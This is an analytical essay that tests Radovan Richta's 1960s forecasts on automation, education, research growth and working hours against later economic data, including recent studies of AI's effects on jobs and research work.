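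The gap then widened. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Czechoslovak output per person was almost level with neighbouring Austria's in 1950 but little more than half of it in 1989. Soviet output per person fell from about 35 per cent of the American level in the mid-1960s to about 31 per cent. Official Soviet figures, which if anything overstated growth, show industrial productivity rising by 6 per cent a year from 1971 to 1975 and by 3.2 per cent a year over the next five years. Numerically controlled machine tools, which are run by a program rather than by hand, were only about 4 per cent of the metalworking equipment that Soviet industry received from 1981 to 1983. By then they made up around half of Japan's machine-tool output by value, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

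In Richta's defense, Czechoslovakia never met his condition, because the Soviet invasion ended its reforms in 1968. But Hungary introduced a milder version of the same ideas that year, with more room for profit and prices, and it also lost ground to the United States. Hungary is the only test available, and it is evidence against him, though weak evidence, because the reform was partial and the government reversed some of it in the 1970s.

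Richta thought Western progress came partly from competition with the socialist bloc, and that without it capitalist firms would tend to hold technology back. That competition ended after 1989. American productivity growth then rose from about 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995 to almost 3 per cent over the following decade, largely because of computers.

His claim still holds in one narrow sense, since no capitalist country has automated all production and most adults still live on wages. Richta noticed that American forecasters expected no fundamental change in the nature of work by 2000, and he took this as a sign of capitalism's limits. The forecasters were right, but socialist countries did not get beyond those limits either. The shift to automation and services, for which he did give dates, went furthest in the countries where he expected it to run into trouble.

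### Did Richta anticipate Industry 4.0?

"Industry 4.0" is a German label from 2011 for factories in which machines, products and suppliers exchange data over networks and adjust production themselves. *Revolution 4.0 and Coronacrisis as a Civilizational Crossroads?* (Džbánková and Sirůček, 2021) presents Richta as a forerunner of this idea. It compares his report with *Průmysl 4.0*, which a Czech team under Vladimír Mařík wrote for the government in 2016. Both reports were officially commissioned and written by large interdisciplinary teams. But the paper calls this "a comparison of the incomparable", because Richta wanted to change society, while Mařík's team mainly wanted Czech industry to keep up with Germany's.

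Richta arguably anticipated some of the technology of Industry 4.0. Besides computer-run plants, he expected programmed machines built from interchangeable modules to automate the production of small batches and even single items, which is close to an aim of Industry 4.0. He also mentioned a Soviet design for an ore mine run by computers, industrial television and remote control. His article does not describe a network between firms, with data passing from customer to factory to supplier.

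Much of this was not original. Wiener had described the computer-controlled factory to Reuther in 1949, and Richta cites John Diebold's 1952 book on the automatic factory. To the extent that Richta's vision resembles Industry 4.0, it also came true later than he predicted. His timetable required the self-adjusting factory to be the normal basis of production by 2000, but governments were still promoting it as a novelty in 2016.

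The claims made for Richta have also grown rather broad. In *Radovan Richta’s legacy is also inspiring for economists*, Džbánková (2025) reviews a monograph in which Sirůček calls him a forerunner of the knowledge society, globalisation and the fourth industrial revolution. If Richta anticipated all of these, he probably did so in fairly general terms. Sirůček also concludes that Richta can justifiably be called a utopian. In their joint paper, Džbánková and Sirůček accept that events bore out his theory only in part, which is a more accurate summary than "forerunner".

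### Displacement again, with AI

The American estimates that Richta quoted had proved wrong by 1986, but AI has revived the question because it can do much of the office work that earlier machines left to people. The best-known evidence of an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The paper uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment of young software developers fell by almost 20 per cent from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

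AI was not the only possible cause of the decline, because technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The three economists compared workers within the same firm, which controls for shocks that hit a whole company, and still found the decline. It was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. This makes AI a plausible cause, though some of the decline began when the models were still quite weak.

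Other studies found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their time, but the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that the American mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

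These results can all be true. New entrants are a small part of the workforce, so a firm that stops hiring juniors and keeps everyone else will barely change an average across the workforce. All three studies covered AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Richta quoted press reports that implied well over 100,000 lost jobs a month in a much smaller economy. Goldman sees pressure on marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology, but it also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Layoff counts miss the jobs that firms never advertise, and they may include cuts that companies blamed on AI but wanted to make anyway.

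HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) that unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November and hiring had stalled. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the growth in output per hour over the year to the third quarter in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). Widespread technological unemployment would raise both the unemployment rate and productivity growth.

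Labour's share of income looks worse for workers. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share had been falling since about 2000, so AI cannot explain most of the decline, though it may be adding to it. The decline also does not fit Richta's theory well. He expected general automation to undermine profits and cause unemployment, but so far unemployment is low and a growing share of income does not go to employees.

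This could mean that compensation is working again, since some occupations are shrinking while others grow, and the total has hardly moved. It could also mean that the old estimates were about sixty years early. In the twentieth century, people who left factories and farms could move into offices and services because machines were bad at that work. AI is now getting better at it, and displacement might well begin with a freeze on junior hiring, which is cheaper than dismissing staff and attracts less attention.

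The first reading fits the national figures better, and office work has not yet fallen by anything near 60 per cent. But the jobs that absorbed displaced workers and proved Richta wrong are now exposed to automation too, so the fact that they absorbed workers before is weaker evidence that they will do so again. If the second reading is right, job losses should spread from young workers to experienced ones in the same occupations, and output per hour should grow faster.

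## How the forecasts about education, science and working time turned out

People leaving the factories could move into research, teaching and technical work only if they had the schooling for it. Richta therefore also forecast higher skills, longer education, a much larger research sector and more free time for learning.

### Skill in automated plants

In the staffing table that Richta took from J. Auerhan, the share of unskilled and briefly trained workers rises to 57 per cent on mechanised lines and then falls to zero in an automatic system. That last figure applies only inside an automatic plant. In the earlier hypothetical example, such plants make 80 per cent of a country's goods but employ only 30 per cent of its production workers. If the other 70 per cent work on mechanised lines, about 40 per cent of all production workers are still unskilled or briefly trained.

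Equipment also explains less about workers' skill than the table suggests. Richta reported that skilled workers made up 25 per cent of manual workers in Czechoslovakia in 1962, compared with 36 per cent in the United States and 41 per cent in West Germany. If mechanisation alone destroyed skill, the United States should have had the lowest share, so training and management evidently mattered too.

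In Auerhan's table, skill falls first and recovers later. James Bright of Harvard Business School had already found the opposite pattern. He studied 13 highly automated American plants for *Does Automation Raise Skill Requirements?* (1958) and ranked their machinery on a 17-step scale, from hand tools to machines that anticipate what is needed and adjust themselves. The skill required of the operator rose over the first few steps, while people still controlled the machine by hand, and then fell as the machine took over control.

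The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Bright studied the operators and Auerhan counted everyone in the plant. When an automatic system replaces its operators, the average skill of the remaining staff rises even if nobody has learned anything, which does not help the operators.

Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith, used Bright's results in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution because this makes labour cheaper and easier to control, and that they use automation for the same purpose. Richta took the same view of mechanisation, noting that Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", did not want workers to think. But he expected automation to reverse this separation, whereas Braverman thought it would continue as long as managers decided how to use the machines.

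Later evidence fits neither of them well. In *Explaining Job Polarization*, Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons (2014) studied 16 Western European countries from 1993 to 2010. The share of employment in middle-paid occupations fell by about 9 percentage points, while the share rose by nearly 6 points in high-paid occupations and nearly 4 in low-paid ones. Computers were good at routine work such as bookkeeping and machine operation, much of which paid middling wages, but bad at tasks such as cleaning a room or washing a patient.

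Richta partly anticipated this, warning that moving people from production into services would at first lower skill levels because much service work was simple. Jean Fourastié expected services to stay hard to automate. Richta thought recent American experience had already refuted him, but Fourastié's forecast proved more accurate over the next half-century.

### Schools and universities

In the mid-1960s, 70 to 80 per cent of young people in the United States and Japan went through secondary school. Richta expected the advanced countries to make full secondary education general within 15 years, or by about 1981.

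Japan met the forecast for secondary education, with 94 per cent of pupils going on to upper secondary school in 1980. In the United States, high-school graduates fell from about 77 per cent of 17-year-olds in 1970 to 71 per cent in 1980, although others earned a certificate later. In France only about a quarter of young people passed the baccalauréat in 1980, and most pupils in England left full-time education at 16. Across the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, 86 per cent of people aged 25 to 34 had finished upper secondary education by 2023. The forecast was right about the direction of change, but its date was decades too early for many countries.

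By the 1980s nearly all Czechoslovak pupils continued past elementary school, but more than half of them went into apprentice training. Richta had wanted a full technical education for everyone, with the basics of scientific method and a good share of the humanities.

His forecast for universities was more cautious. He thought that around 2000 half of young people in the more advanced countries might receive higher education, unless the trend ran into social barriers. The share was then 12 to 15 per cent in the Soviet Union, Canada and France, and over 30 per cent in the United States. To rise from 12 or 15 per cent to half in 34 years, it had to grow by about 4 per cent a year. Richta reported growth of more than 5 per cent a year in the 1950s, so his forecast allowed for a slowdown.

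The fairest year for the test is 2010, because most people who were students around 2000 were then between 25 and 34. The table gives approximate OECD figures for the percentage of that age group with a higher education qualification, including qualifications from short college courses.

| | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 57 | 66 |
| Canada | 56 | 67 |
| France | 43 | 52 |
| United States | 42 | 51 |
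| Czechia | 23 | 34 |
| OECD average | 38 | 47 |

This is one of Richta's best forecasts. Japan and Canada met it on time, and France and the United States were about a decade late.

Czechoslovakia was much further behind, and the social barriers there were real. The communist government fixed the number of university places and screened applicants for their politics. Pay was another problem. Richta reported that Czechoslovak engineers earned only 30 to 40 per cent more than the average industrial wage, compared with well over 100 per cent more in the United States. Some universities could not fill their places. In a survey of young people around Ostrava, an industrial city, only 6 to 7 per cent expected to become university-educated specialists.

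Richta's figure was more accurate than his reasoning. He expected education to spread because production would need it, but the OECD's 2023 survey of adult skills found that nearly a quarter of workers had higher qualifications than their jobs required. Some of the growth in degrees probably came from competition for good jobs rather than the needs of automatic plants.

Richta also expected education to continue throughout life and to move from the edge of working life to its centre. Lifelong learning is common, but it is not at the centre of most people's lives. According to Eurostat, 47 per cent of adults in the European Union took part in education or training during a year in 2022. Only about 13 per cent did so in any four-week period in 2023, which suggests that much of it consisted of short courses. Graduates took part more than twice as often as people who had left school early.

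Richta correctly predicted that technology would give people access to knowledge at any time. He expected this to happen gradually through radio, television, telex and video recorders. The internet has provided that access more completely than any of these devices, though giving people the time or the wish to study has proved harder.

### The size of science

In the mid-1960s about 3.5 million specialists worked in science worldwide, and 11 million people took part in it in some way. Richta wrote that the research sector was growing by 8 per cent a year and doubling every decade, and that forecasters expected this to continue for decades. He also repeated J. D. Bernal's estimate that science would employ at least 20 per cent of all workers "in the historically foreseeable future". In time science would overtake industry in size.

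Growth was far slower than forecast. The United States had about half a million research scientists and engineers in 1965. Doubling every decade would have produced more than 5 million by 2000, but the actual number was about 1 million. If the doubling had continued, researchers would now make up around a fifth of the American workforce, as Bernal expected, rather than about 1 per cent. Even in the countries with the most research, research staff, including technicians and assistants, make up 2 to 3 per cent of workers. UNESCO counted 8.9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, whereas doubling from Richta's 3.5 million specialists would have given well over 100 million.

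Bernal gave no date, so his estimate could still come true, but nothing in the record suggests that it will. American spending on research and development was about 2.8 per cent of national output in the mid-1960s and 2.6 per cent in 2000.

The end of the doubling was foreseeable. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science whom Richta cited on exponential growth, had explained in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that such growth has to flatten, since otherwise scientists would eventually outnumber people. Richta admitted that nobody knew at what level science would become saturated, but he assumed in his planning that this level was far off. He wanted the number of people in science and research in Czechoslovakia to rise from 5 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent of the number in industry over about twenty years. The country never came near this, and the figure for the Czech Republic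 is about 6 per cent today.

Richta argued that each discovery makes further discoveries easier. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues found that discoveries were instead requiring more research effort. By their estimate, doubling the number of components on a computer chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Knowledge does accumulate, as Richta said, but the easier problems tend to be solved first, so doubling a country's research staff is unlikely to double its rate of progress.

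### Working hours and free time

Richta's figures for working time are a calculation without a date. In 1966 Czechoslovak workers averaged 48 hours a week, including overtime. Shopping, housework, travel to work and other necessities took the average adult another 30 to 35 hours, and took women almost twice as long as men. This left 12 to 15 hours free. Richta proposed two steps:

| Hours per week | 1966 | First step | Second step |
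|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 48 | 40 | 30 |
| Necessities outside work | 30–35 | 25 | 15 |
| Free time | 12–15 | about 30 | about 50 |

Nearly half of the extra free time was to come from better shops, transport and services. This was sensible, since an hour spent queuing reduces free time as much as an hour of overtime does.

Filipcová (1966), a member of Richta's team, cited a forecast by Fourastié in *Několik poznámek k problematice volného času v technicky rozvinuté společnosti* ("Some notes on leisure in a technically developed society"). He expected that around 2000 people would work 30 hours a week for 40 weeks a year, or 1,200 hours a year. Over a 35-year career this came to about 40,000 hours, in a life of some 700,000.

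No rich country's average working year fell to 1,200 hours. By OECD estimates, the average French worker worked about 2,000 hours in 1970, 1,560 in 2000 and 1,500 in 2023. Germans averaged about 1,340 hours in 2023, partly because many work part-time. The American average fell only from about 1,900 hours to 1,800 between 1970 and 2023. Czechs still averaged about 1,900 hours in 2000, and Czech law did not set a 40-hour week until 2001.

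The economist John Maynard Keynes had made a similar mistake in 1930, when he predicted a 15-hour week within a century. *Revisiting Keynes Predictions About Work and Leisure* (2024) reports that full-time workers in rich countries average 35 to 42 hours a week, and that most of the decline came before the last few decades. Richta and Fourastié wrote near the end of a long fall in hours and assumed it would continue.

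The forecasts about working time look better over a longer period. Ausubel and Grubler calculated that the average British worker's lifetime hours at work fell from 124,000 in 1856 to 69,000 in 1981. If the historic trend continued, the working week would average 27 hours by 2050. Richta's 30-hour week would then arrive in the 2030s, but the trend has been much weaker since 1981.

Free time has come closer to what Richta hoped for than working hours have. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, found that American men gained 6 to 9 hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, mostly by spending less time in paid work, and that women gained 4 to 8 hours, mostly by doing less housework. Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) reports that highly educated American men had 33.2 hours of free time a week in 2007, slightly less than in 1985. That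 figure is about what Richta hoped for from his first step, although researchers define free time in different ways. There is no sign of his second step, to 50 hours.

### Why the gains went into consumption

American output per hour has nearly tripled since 1966. In theory, Americans could have kept their 1960s standard of living while working about 14 hours a week, but they mostly took higher incomes instead.

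Filipcová explained this choice before most of it had happened. A society can use higher productivity to work less or to consume more, and each cut in hours slows the growth of living standards. But new possessions also take time to enjoy. A family with a car, a television and a weekend cottage wants both more free time and more money, so people can feel more rushed even as their working hours fall. She cites research on soldiers' leisure in which 70 to 72 per cent of respondents underestimated their free time by at least four hours a week.

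She also quoted Fourastié's account of surveys in which heads of households said how much income they needed. On average, they named 25 to 30 per cent more than they had. Households with three to five times as much income gave much the same answer, and families took only about two years to treat a higher standard of living as normal.

This is a problem for Richta, who believed that basic needs would eventually be satisfied. He accepted that socialist countries would have to go through a period of mass consumption, and he estimated that real consumption per person in Czechoslovakia would have to about triple before people turned to education and creative activity. American consumption per person has roughly tripled since 1966, from a much higher starting point, but full-time workers there have not moved to a 30-hour week. Fourastié's surveys had already suggested that they would not.

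Rising wants cannot be the whole explanation, because Germans want cars and holidays too. In *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe* (2005), Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote attributed most of the difference to European unions and labour laws. A union or a parliament can obtain a shorter week for everybody, which one person can rarely negotiate. Richta was therefore right that social institutions matter for working time, though the most effective ones were in capitalist countries.

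A recent experiment shows that some employers could go further. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor, Orla Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. Their employers reorganised the work and then cut hours for six months without cutting pay. Average hours fell by about five a week. Compared with employees at 12 organisations that made no change, these employees had less burnout and their job satisfaction and health improved. Most employers kept the shorter week. But they had all volunteered, so the results are probably a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital or factory that is already short of staff.

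Without such an agreement, saved time tends to go back into work. Chatbots saved the Danish workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's study roughly an hour in a 37-hour week. More than 80 per cent of them used that time for other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure.

### Do people keep the creative work?

All four forecasts depend on the idea that machines take over simple work and leave discovery to people. More schooling raises production only if educated people are still needed to make and apply discoveries. The growth of science was also supposed to provide jobs for many former factory workers.

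Research work is now partly automated. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

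The first of these resembles the control-panel work that Richta expected automation to leave to people for a while, so it is not very surprising that machines do it well. The overall rate is a bigger problem for his forecast. A researcher's job also includes choosing the question and judging the answer, but junior researchers usually learn to do both by working on tasks that take a few hours.

Mathematics is about as pure a case of creative work as Richta could have chosen, and many people training for it have become less confident of a career in it. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70 per cent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October,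 when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. The survey measures expectations, and universities have not yet cut posts on that scale.

Richta knew enough to see this difficulty. He had read about self-improving machines, and his colleague Miloslav Král expected machine intelligence to overtake people and, as Public Seminar puts it, gain independence. The team published both views without working out what Král's would mean for Richta's plan.

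One possible answer is Richta's idea that creative activity would become a human need in its own right, which people would pursue without outside pressure. If he was right, they can go on doing mathematics after machines have become better at it, as people still play chess. But his economic argument was that spending on people's education and free time would pay for itself through their discoveries, and that argument gets weaker as machines make more of the discoveries.
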